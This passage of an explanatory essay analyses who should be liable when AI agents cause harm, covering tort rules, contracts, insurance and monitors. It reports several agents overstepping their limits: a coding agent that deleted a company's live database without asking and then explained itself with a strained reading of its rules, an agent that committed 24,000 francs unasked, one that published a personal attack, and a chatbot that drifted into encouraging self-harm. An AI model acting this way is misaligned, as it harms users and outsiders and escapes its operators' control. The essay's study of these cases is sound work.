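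The volume held the live database. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane believes the agent broke both PocketOS's own rules and Cursor's standing instructions. Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user asks for them. Read literally, that rule covered only commands to git, a program for tracking changes to code, but a sensible reader would be unlikely to take it as permission to wipe a database. The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, as is any model's account of its own reasons.

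Railway agrees with Crane about the command and the token but disputes other parts of Crane's account. Crane wrote that every Railway token could do anything in an account. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane also thought the backups had been deleted with the volume, leaving only a three-month-old copy, but Railway had other copies stored elsewhere. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both sides told ABC News that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane. The lasting harm was therefore a weekend of disruption and extra work, rather than three months of lost records.

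### What each company controlled

| Company | What it controlled | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the model's developer | Claude's training | Its models sometimes act boldly on their own judgment | Train Claude to ask before deleting anything |
| Anysphere, the maker of Cursor | The agent's standing instructions and approval settings | According to Crane, a Cursor agent had ignored an order to stop in December 2025 | Make a person approve destructive commands |
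| Railway, the cloud provider | What tokens could do and how fast deletions took effect | Another customer had lost live data through the same command | Delay every deletion by 48 hours |
| PocketOS, the customer | The task, the files the agent could read, the token and its own backups | It had stored the token, but says it did not know the token could delete data | Use a narrower token and keep a recent copy of its data elsewhere |

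The evidence about what Railway knew is unusually good. On 13 April a customer deleted the wrong volume with the same command and asked for help on Railway's forum. The thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), includes an employee's reply that the command deletes data immediately and permanently. People who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but this did not apply to commands sent by software. Around the same time, another customer complained in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* (johanstivenrengifo) that Railway's built-in AI agent had deleted a disk of data.

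Railway extended the 48-hour delay to software commands within a week of the PocketOS deletion (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). An American court might not accept this change as proof of earlier carelessness. But the forum reply and the dashboard safeguard both predate the accident and suggest that Railway could have taken an easy precaution sooner.

The case against Anysphere depends more on whether PocketOS had let the agent run commands without approval, which Crane does not say. Cursor's documentation described guardrails that could stop commands from destroying live systems, and Crane says PocketOS had set the tool up as such vendors advise. If PocketOS had allowed commands to run without approval, Anysphere can blame it for switching off a safeguard, but otherwise the safeguard failed.

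Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI", which makes PocketOS sound like the owner. Crane called the incident a failure by Cursor and Railway. The AI Incident Database's page on Cursor lists it as a developer, and Brinsa points out that a model maker, an application company and even a business customer can all do a developer's work. Under a rule that makes "the developer" pay, Anthropic and Anysphere would be left to argue about which of them was the developer.

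### Following the level of autonomy

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, would divide responsibility by how much control the user has. It sorts agents into five levels according to how broad their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and how freely they can access outside systems. At levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user remains largely liable. At level 5, an agent decides for itself how to pursue open-ended goals, and developers bear more of the liability. The brief's summary starts moving responsibility towards developers at level 3, but its main text leaves it with the user at that level.

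The model is British law on self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then reclaim the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is generally not criminally responsible for how the car drives itself, and the company behind the technology must answer for that instead. The person can become responsible again after a proper warning to take over.

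Interface admits that the comparison has limits. Britain requires self-driving cars to pass an official approval process. AI agents have no equivalent, so users need to take more care in choosing an agent. When the brief appeared in April 2025, no such cars were in use on British roads, and there was little evidence of how well the rules worked.

PocketOS's agent chose its own steps and could send commands to outside services. That suggests level 4 if it could act without approval, and perhaps level 3 if it needed approval. At level 4, responsibility would move mainly to Anthropic and Anysphere, both of which Interface counts as developers. Interface says an effective system would often make such companies jointly responsible, because a victim can rarely tell which of them was at fault.

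But the level depends partly on a setting the customer controls. A customer who turns off approvals makes the agent more autonomous, and the scheme then assigns that customer less responsibility. Interface recognises that users might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if they expected to owe nothing, so it would still require them to choose and supervise their agents sensibly. This is a good correction, but it means that a court cannot rely on the level alone and still has to examine what each party did with the control it had.

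The scheme also has no obvious place for Railway, which neither built nor used the agent. In the comparison with cars, Railway resembles the operator of a level crossing without a barrier. If a self-driving car stops on the tracks, the car may be badly designed, but the crossing's operator may also have to pay.

### Following the interaction

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) classifies the harmful step rather than the agent. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan together. It distinguishes using AI as a tool, where the user controls every step, from collaborative planning, where a person and an AI each do part of the planning, and autonomous drift, where the AI starts pursuing an aim nobody gave it.

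A court would look at the log, a record of the user's instructions, the agent's actions and any approvals, and ask four questions:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Do the agent's recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful act?
3. Was the act within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent do something high-risk, such as an irreversible act or one affecting outsiders, without confirmation?

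Yao tries the method on four cases. In one, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a sponsorship. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Heyneman chose the goal but not the method, so Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose client is generally not liable for how the contractor does the work. The companies that let the agent commit money without a spending limit or a confirmation step could be liable instead. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly let it make payments at its own discretion.

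In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case, lawyers relied on ChatGPT and filed a brief citing court decisions it had invented. If ChatGPT had presented them as real decisions it had looked up, its developer might be liable for negligent misrepresentation. If ChatGPT had clearly labelled them as unverified, the lawyers would bear most of the responsibility.

In another case, drawn from lawsuits against Character Technologies, a companion chatbot gradually begins to encourage a vulnerable user to harm themselves. Nothing the user asked for leads to this, so Yao calls it drift, assigns the user no responsibility and holds the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

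In the remaining case, an agent wrote and published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains a software project after he rejected its code. Its operator had told it to find bugs and blog about its work, and reportedly did not read the post before it was published. Yao would base the operator's share of the blame on how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent and whether there had been warning signs. The developer or deployer might still bear most of the blame if the system let an agent publish such claims without review.

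The comparison with a contractor is incomplete because an injured person can sue a careless contractor but not an AI agent. Yao fills this gap by holding the companies that gave the agent its abilities responsible for its methods. That may be good policy, but it does not follow from the law on contractors.

The four questions work fairly well for PocketOS. A person had set a goal, and the agent deleted the volume in a misguided attempt to get past an obstacle to that goal. The question about permissions is harder to answer because, as Brinsa observes, the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded its access. The last question has a clear answer, because the agent deleted live data without asking anyone.

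Yao would probably treat this as an unauthorised method of reaching an authorised goal. The main defendants would then be the companies that could have required confirmation. Anysphere is one, and Railway might be another, since Yao lists tool providers among the possible defendants. If PocketOS had knowingly turned off approvals, it would bear part of the blame, but Yao would still expect the agent to check before serious, irreversible acts, whatever the general setting. If a company controlled the logs and kept poor ones, the court could assume that proper logs would have counted against it.

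### Whoever runs the system

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argues that regulation works best when the one party most able to prevent a harm takes full responsibility for it, and that this party is whoever deploys the model.

It isn't obvious who deployed the agent at PocketOS. PocketOS started it, Anysphere supplied the software that directed it, and Anthropic does not let customers download Claude. The post's examples suggest that it was Anthropic, which would stay responsible for Claude even on Google's hardware. The post also says the rule should reach only a tiny percentage of users. Anthropic might then have to pay even though it had never seen the token that was misused and could not have added the delay that was missing. That would contradict the reason for the rule, because Anthropic was not the party best able to prevent this deletion. If deploying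 an agent instead means putting it to work, PocketOS would bear the whole loss.

The rule is clearer for open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. If PocketOS had run a copy of DeepSeek on its own computers, it would be the owner. This makes some sense, because the developer would have no control over that copy and PocketOS could remove the copy's safeguards.

A rule that held only the operator liable would give the developer little reason to make the model safe before release, which is its last chance to do so. It would also leave some victims suing defendants with very little money. A commenter on the post predicted that individuals would set up companies just to hold the liability. It would be better to hold the operator liable first and also let victims sue a developer that had released the model carelessly. Another commenter thought punishing the creator would achieve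 little while other people kept running copies, and wanted the law to ban anyone from running a model that had done something very bad.

For PocketOS, the choice of method greatly affects who is responsible. Responsibility falls mainly on Anthropic and Anysphere under Interface's levels, on Anysphere and perhaps Railway under Yao's questions, and probably on Anthropic alone under the forum post's rule. Yao's answer fits the facts best, because the deletion should have required a confirmation step, which either nobody had provided or somebody had switched off, but it also takes the most evidence to reach. Interface's levels would be easier to use before an accident, for example when an insurer sets a premium, and the forum post's rule would leave a victim with much less to argue.

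None of the three deals fully with PocketOS's own mistakes. PocketOS kept a powerful token where the agent could find it and had no recent backup of its own. Railway probably had the cheapest precaution, but a court could reasonably reduce any award to PocketOS for those mistakes.

### When several companies are liable

A court does not have to choose one owner. Yao complains that public debate treats either the user or the developer as wholly responsible, although tort law has long had ways of dividing liability.

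Suppose a rental firm lost $20,000 because of the deletion, and a court held Railway 50 per cent responsible, Anysphere 30 per cent and PocketOS 20 per cent. Under joint and several liability, the firm could collect the whole $20,000 from any of them. If PocketOS paid it all, it could then seek $10,000 from Railway and $6,000 from Anysphere in a claim for contribution. If Anysphere had gone bankrupt, the other two would have to cover its share. Some American states instead limit each defendant to its own share, at least for some losses, and under that rule the rental firm would bear Anysphere's unpaid $6,000 itself.

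Joint liability therefore means that the victim doesn't have to work out the shares or find a solvent defendant for each one. The British vehicle law has a similar effect, because the insurer pays the victim before the companies argue. How such shares affect the care each company takes is a separate, economic question.

The rental firm still needs a valid claim against each company. It lost only money, and negligence law often does not cover purely financial loss. Its contract with PocketOS may well give it a better claim against PocketOS than against Anysphere or Railway, with which it had no dealings. PocketOS could then have to pay first and try to recover the money from its suppliers.

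### What a contract can shift

The suppliers' contracts make that difficult. Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, a customer who lets the tool run code automatically assumes all the risks, expressly including data loss. The terms also limit Anysphere's total liability to the customer to six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. ConductAtlas' *Auto-Code Execution Risk Assumption* records that the clause on automatic execution was in force on 30 April, six days after the deletion. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) describes an earlier change that made users bear all the risks of the model's suggestions.

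Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) requires customers to make their own backups, excludes liability for lost data and caps other claims at twelve months' fees. These limits do not apply to gross negligence, and PocketOS might argue that Railway's forum reply showed gross negligence. That would be hard to argue because Railway's documentation warned that the command was permanent. PocketOS may also have been on a plan with different terms.

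Suppose PocketOS paid $40 a month for Cursor and $500 a month for Railway, and had to pay its customers $200,000. Under terms like these, it could recover at most $240 from Anysphere and $6,000 from Railway, even if both had been careless and PocketOS had not. Interface notes that businesses further down the supply chain often bear an unfair share of the burden because they have less bargaining power.

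Anthropic's terms for its business customers are similar. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap* summarises them as excluding liability for lost data and limiting claims to twelve months' fees. But PocketOS used Claude through Cursor and may have had no contract with Anthropic. If so, the cap would not bind PocketOS, but it would have to sue in tort, where the rule on financial loss could defeat its claim.

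People outside these contracts have not agreed to the limits. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's view that terms between businesses and vendors "do not bind consumers or regulators". It also describes a discrimination case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. The court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday's tool had acted as an agent of the employers that used it, so Workday could be directly liable, not just the employers.

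Suppose the agent at PocketOS had instead altered a maintenance record, and a customer had crashed a car with faulty brakes as a result. She could sue any of the companies whose carelessness contributed, and the $100 limit would not apply to her. Anysphere could still try to recover the money from PocketOS, because Cursor's terms require customers to reimburse it for claims arising from their misuse of the tool or breach of the terms. It might argue that PocketOS had broken its promise to provide suitable safeguards. If PocketOS could not afford to reimburse it, Anysphere would still owe the driver the full amount it was liable for.

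## Would strict liability make AI systems safer?

The prospect of paying for an accident can change what every company involved does before anyone is hurt. Many supporters of strict liability expect a developer that must pay for every accident to work harder to prevent accidents, and economic theory partly supports them. But a firm that can afford to pay damages may take many of the same precautions under negligence, and a firm with little money may take too few under either rule.

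### Care and activity

In a 1980 article, the economist Steven Shavell distinguished how safely people do something (care) from how much of it they do (activity). A motorist takes more care by slowing down near a school, and reduces activity by walking there instead. Courts seldom consider how often people do something when they judge negligence, so a careful motorist has no financial reason to leave the car at home. Under strict liability, the motorist would have to consider the danger to other people when deciding both how to drive and whether to drive.

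The same distinction applies to AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm runs an AI agent 1,000 times a year. Without a monitor, the agent has a 5 per cent chance each year of doing $1 million of damage to outsiders, an expected loss of $50,000, or $50 a run. A monitor costs $20 a run and cuts the chance to 1 per cent, which reduces the expected loss to $10 a run. The monitor prevents $40 of expected harm for $20, so a firm that runs the agent without one is negligent under the Hand formula.

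A firm that can pay its debts will buy the monitor under either rule, because going without it would cost $50 a run. Under negligence, the firm pays only $20 for the monitor, which frees it from liability. Under strict liability, it also pays $10 for the accidents that still happen, for a total of $30.

The firm will do more runs under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence, it will go ahead with a run worth $25 to it, because the run costs it only $20. But the run also imposes $10 of expected harm on outsiders, so its total cost of $30 exceeds its value. Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay for that harm too, so it would lose $5 on the run and skip it, along with every other run worth less than $30 to it.

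In this example, strict liability leads to fewer runs without making each run safer. But that assumes a court would recognise every worthwhile precaution. Suppose the firm could also spend $3 a run on research into why its agent cheats, which would halve the remaining risk and save $5. The firm would pay for this research under strict liability but probably not under negligence, because a court is unlikely to call a firm careless for not doing research when it has a working monitor. This is probably the best argument that strict liability would make AI systems themselves safer, since much of AI safety depends on research that judges are badly placed to assess.

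Strict liability could also weaken the incentive Rane describes for developers not to look for dangers. A developer that has to pay whether or not it knew of a danger loses much less by looking for it. But it would still have a reason to hide that its model had caused a particular loss.

The effect on activity can be harmful, though, when a run benefits other people. If the $25 run is a safety test whose published results are worth another $20 to other companies, its total value is $45 and its cost is $30. Under strict liability the firm would still skip it unless somebody paid the firm for the benefit to others. Ramakrishnan's argument about benefits that developers cannot charge for is strongest in cases like this.

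### Firms that cannot pay

Now suppose the firm has assets of only $200,000. If its agent does $1 million of damage, the firm loses everything it has and the victim bears the other $800,000. The firm is judgment-proof for most of the loss, and this changes what each choice costs it per run:

| Firm and rule | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full, strict liability | $50 | $30 |
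| Can pay in full, negligence | $50 | $20 |
| Has $200,000, strict liability | $10 | $22 |
| Has $200,000, negligence | $10 | $20 |

Under strict liability, the monitor saves the poorer firm $8 a run by cutting the damages it expects to pay from $10 to $2. Under negligence, it saves the firm the whole $10. The monitor costs $20, so the firm won't buy it under either rule. The firm will also go ahead with any run worth more than $10 to it, even though each run causes $50 of expected harm.

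Strict liability can make a firm with limited assets less careful than negligence would. The firm would need $500,000 in assets for the monitor to be worth buying under strict liability, but only $400,000 under negligence, because buying it would then remove the firm's liability completely. A firm with $450,000 would therefore buy the monitor only under negligence.

OpenAI could easily pay for Hugging Face's repairs, so this problem does not arise for the July breach. It is more serious for small deployers, and for large developers whose models could do billions of dollars of damage. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, also mention people who misuse a model. Terrorists who used one to build a weapon would be liable, but a court would be unlikely to find enough assets to cover the damages.

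Some businesses appear to have deliberately become judgment-proof. In 1990, Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated that companies' efforts to avoid liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20 per cent between 1967 and 1980. Anna Alberini and David Austin later studied toxic spills in states with and without strict liability, and found signs that strict liability had shifted risky work to smaller firms. An AI company could shift risky work to a subsidiary quite cheaply, because a subsidiary that runs a rented model needs few assets of its own.

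### Making sure there is money to pay

One remedy is to require every firm that runs such agents to buy insurance for the full $1 million. If the insurer can check whether a firm uses a monitor, it can charge $50 a run without one and $10 with one, ignoring its own expenses. The monitor saves the firm $40 a run in premiums, so even the poorest firm will buy it. If the insurer cannot check, it has to charge every firm the same price, so no firm saves on premiums by buying the monitor. The insurer will therefore expect firms to go without it and charge $50. Victims still get paid, and firms stop doing runs worth less than $50 to them, but the agents are no safer.

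A legislature could instead require a minimum level of assets. With a $500,000 minimum, the monitor would just pay for itself under strict liability, but the firm would take into account only half of the remaining harm, because it could pay only half of a $1 million claim. With a $1 million minimum, it would take all of that harm into account. An insurer would not need to watch the firm, but the rule would exclude a careful start-up with a good monitor and $300,000 in assets.

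Punitive damages do little to deter a firm that has only $200,000 to lose, because it loses the same amount whether the award is $1 million or $10 million. Weil's version would work somewhat better, since he would add the damages to smaller accidents, when the firm might still have money to pay them. He would also require insurance, but some states, including California and New York, do not allow insurers to pay punitive damages. Those states would have to change that rule for his plan to work as intended.

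A regulator could require the monitor. Going without one saves the firm $20,000 a year, so if inspectors visited one firm in five each year, a fine of a little over $100,000 would make this unprofitable. The fine would deter even a poor firm, because inspections are much more common than accidents and the fine can therefore be small enough for the firm to pay. But the regulator has to know which precaution to require, and like negligence, the requirement gives a compliant firm no reason to skip the runs worth between $20 and $30.

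Insurance comes closest to solving both problems in the example when insurers can price it accurately. When insurers cannot see what their customers are doing, requiring a precaution and inspecting regularly is likely to prevent more accidents. Liability could still apply to whatever the regulator missed.

### Leaving the remaining loss with the manufacturer

Developers are often richer than the businesses that use their models, which is a practical reason to make them pay for accidents that happen despite everyone's care. *Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) derives a similar rule, called manufacturer residual liability, from a formal model of incentives. A robot's operator pays if only the operator was careless, and the victim bears the loss if only the victim was. If both took proper care, the manufacturer pays. In *Liability or no liability?* (Parisi), the manufacturer's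 liability includes accidents that no defect or malfunction caused.

In the model, the expected loss from accidents is

(w × z ÷ r) × p × L

where w is how much the operator uses the robot, z is how much the victim does things that bring them into contact with it, and r is the manufacturer's spending on the robot, including safety research. L is the loss if an accident happens, and p is a probability that falls as the operator and the victim take more care. The research is durable, meaning that once the manufacturer has found a safer algorithm, every later use benefits from it.

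The manufacturer pays for the accidents that remain, so it keeps spending on research until the last dollar prevents just one dollar of expected harm. This is also the best amount of spending for society. Guerra and colleagues doubt that courts could achieve the same result through negligence rules, because judges rarely have the information to decide how much safer a manufacturer should have made its robot.

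The rule's main weakness is that careful operators pay for no accidents, so they use their robots too much. In the model, the manufacturer solves this by charging for each use. In the earlier example, the firm would buy the $20 monitor to avoid being careless, and the developer would pay the remaining $10 a run. If the developer added $10 to its price for each run, the firm would face the full cost of $30. AI companies already charge many customers by use, so they could collect such a fee fairly easily, though not from people who had downloaded a model and ran it on their own computers.

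The rule would also give developers a reason to keep good records, because a developer could avoid paying by proving that the operator had been careless. That would help courts find out what happened. But the developer would hold the records and would gain from blaming the operator, so victims and operators would need access to those records.

Some of the model's assumptions fit AI agents poorly. It covers only robots whose human operators have some control, even if they merely carry out maintenance or respond to warnings. PocketOS could limit what its agent could reach, but nobody could realistically have intervened during the nine seconds the agent took to delete the database. The model also treats the manufacturer as a single company, so it cannot divide the loss between Anthropic and Anysphere. It assumes the manufacturer can always pay. Its results about prices depend on strong competition,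 but only a few companies train frontier models.

### What insurers cover now

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that many insurers are preparing to exclude AI. State regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to leave AI damage out of corporate policies, according to an April 2026 report by The Information. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, drafted an exclusion for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, it could apply even if a claimant only alleged that AI was involved.

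AIG obtained permission to use an exclusion but said it had no current plans to apply it. Carrier Management (2026) describes three standard exclusions for generative AI from ISO, which writes policy wording that many American insurers use. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation from a general liability policy. In July 2026, ISO's parent company, Verisk, did not know how many insurers had adopted the exclusions. One lawyer expected many to adopt them but thought competition for customers might hold some back. According to CSIS, ISO confirmed in the same month that it was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

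Insurers that cover cyberattacks have mostly responded differently. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that they were generally clarifying how their existing policies apply to AI. Those policies usually pay only after a security event, such as a break-in. If a company lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws, and the agent exploits one and exposes customers' data, the insurer may dispute the claim because there was no outside hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access. Some insurers were also discussing excluding losses when one model's failure affects many customers at once, or when an agent working as designed makes a costly decision.

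Most insurance cover for AI risks is currently unintended. Douglas cites a finding that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI risks is in "silent" policies, which neither mention AI nor exclude it. These policies help victims whose claims succeed, but they do little to make agents safer, because a company whose premium takes no account of its agents saves nothing on it by supervising them.

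A few newer policies connect cover to safety. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that a platform for coding agents gained a certificate that comes with insurance underwritten at Lloyd's of London. *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that a start-up called Harbor raised $10 million in October to monitor its clients' agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. An insurer that supplied the monitor would know whether the client was using it. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the insurer Cowbell began selling small businesses a policy in November for harm by AI agents that standard policies do not cover.

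The insurance available is still small compared with the largest possible losses. Specialist insurers offer up to $25 million or $50 million per customer, according to CSIS, and OpenAI has reportedly obtained cover of up to about $300 million. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Insurers also find it hard to estimate an average claim because losses vary so widely, from the few hundred dollars that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to Anthropic's settlement.

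A fault in one widely used model could also harm thousands of insured companies at once, and insurers rely on most customers not having accidents at the same time. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents, licensed organisations to check how companies use AI, and a federal scheme for losses too large for private insurers. The database and checks would help insurers reward careful customers. A federal scheme would compensate more victims, but unless developers paid into it according to their risk, it could weaken their reasons to prevent the worst accidents.

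Even a large insurance market does not guarantee that policyholders will take much care. In a 2025 study that CSIS discusses, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude that insurance against cyberattacks did little to improve security. Insurers competed on price, asked for shallow precautions, enforced them inconsistently, and routinely reimbursed ransoms.

### Fuel tanks, cars and aircraft

Insurance has worked better where insurers could assess the risk. American owners of underground fuel tanks must show that they can pay to clean up leaks, and many relied on public funds that did not charge more for riskier tanks. When Michigan stopped offering such a fund in the 1990s, owners had to buy private insurance, whose price depended on features such as a tank's age and type. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) studied 14 years of records for individual sites and found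 that the change reduced leaks by more than 20 per cent. They estimated that it prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years.

The example of fuel tank insurance supports requiring AI firms to buy insurance, provided that insurers can charge according to risk. But the risk from a fuel tank is easier to price, because the tank stays in place and insurers had records of many earlier leaks. An AI agent can become more dangerous overnight if its owner changes a permission or the developer updates the model. An insurer would need continuous access to the agent's settings and logs to price its risk as accurately.

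Evidence from car accidents is more mixed. From the 1970s, some American states adopted "no-fault" laws, which limited injured people's right to sue and had their own insurers pay them instead. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) compared all the states between 1970 and 1998 and estimated that reducing drivers' liability had increased traffic deaths by about 6 per cent. They also estimated that insurance itself had made drivers less careful. David Loughran (2001), of the research organisation RAND, found no clear effect of no-fault laws on fatal accidents. Both studies examined the effects of reducing ordinary fault-based liability, so they provide little evidence on whether strict liability would improve on negligence.

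Making manufacturers pay can also affect how careful users are. A 1994 American law barred most claims against the makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) compared planes on either side of that age and found that accidents became less likely once the manufacturer's liability ended. Owners and pilots seem to have taken more care when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. This suggests that a rule for AI should keep careless users responsible, as manufacturer residual liability does. But the finding applies less well to an outsider such as Hugging Face, which had no control over the agents.

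Shavell himself is sceptical about product liability for widely sold goods. In a 2010 article, he and A. Mitchell Polinsky reviewed studies of aircraft, cars and vaccines and found no good evidence that liability had made them safer. They argued that regulation and the fear of losing customers already encourage manufacturers to be careful. Both incentives are weaker when AI agents harm strangers, because there is little regulation so far and a developer's customers may not care much about damage to other people's computers.

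None of these studies measured the effect of moving a new kind of software from negligence to strict liability. They support the narrower claim that people respond to the costs they expect to bear when someone can measure the risk and they cannot avoid paying. AI developers probably respond the same way, but the size of the effect on fuel leaks is not a reliable guide to how large it would be for rogue agents.

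### Innovation and smaller companies

Strict liability is more likely to deter useful activities, such as a clinic using AI to schedule appointments, if the clinic cannot buy insurance. CSIS argues that an activity many American businesses cannot insure is effectively prohibited for them. Suppliers' contracts already leave much of the risk with smaller customers, and strict liability could increase that risk before insurers are ready to cover it.

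Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, adds that laws written for a particular technology tend to protect established companies, which have the most influence over the details. His examples include a 1901 Minnesota law that required licensed lift operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and presumably benefited the operators' union. This is a good argument against a long list of technical duties for AI developers, but a weaker one against strict liability, which does not require legislators to choose a technology or a precaution. Dickinson considers strict liability a viable option for physical injuries caused by AI.

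He thinks people's own insurance would usually handle losses that are nobody's fault more efficiently than a lawsuit. Hugging Face, for example, could insure itself against break-ins and collect without proving anything about OpenAI. But Hugging Face would then be paying premiums for a risk that OpenAI created, and OpenAI would have no reason to do the extra research that only strict liability rewards.

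Studies of manufacturers suggest that liability can either encourage or discourage innovation. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) compared large American manufacturers with different liability costs. At low and moderate levels, companies with higher costs did more product research, probably to find safer designs. At the average level in the sample, liability had raised the ratio of research spending to sales by about 15 per cent, but at very high levels it lowered the ratio.

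A case from medicine is more worrying. Around 1990, a company called Vitek went bankrupt after its jaw implants failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the small amount of Teflon in each one. DuPont won nearly every case but spent millions of dollars on its defense, and several large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) found that patents for implants then fell by roughly a third compared with patents for other medical devices.

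AI has a similar supply chain, in which a small business may go bankrupt and leave its victims to sue the large developer that supplied its model. A developer that earned little from hospitals might stop selling to them for the same reason. But implants were a tiny market for DuPont, whereas selling models to other businesses is central to many AI developers' work, so they would have more reason to stay and raise their prices. Still, the case suggests that making developers pay for every mistake their customers make could leave hospitals without useful products, which is another reason to keep careless deployers liable.

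Whether strict liability favours large companies depends mostly on insurance. In the earlier example, an uninsured firm with $200,000 pays $10 a run while a richer competitor pays $30, so strict liability alone gives the poorer and less careful firm an advantage. If both must insure and the insurer can check for monitors, both pay $30. But if the law lets the large firm cover its own losses while the small one has to buy cover from an insurer that cannot see what the firm does, the large firm pays $30 a run and the small one pays $50. The small firm would then need a cheap way to prove that its agents were under control, such as an independent certificate that insurers trusted.
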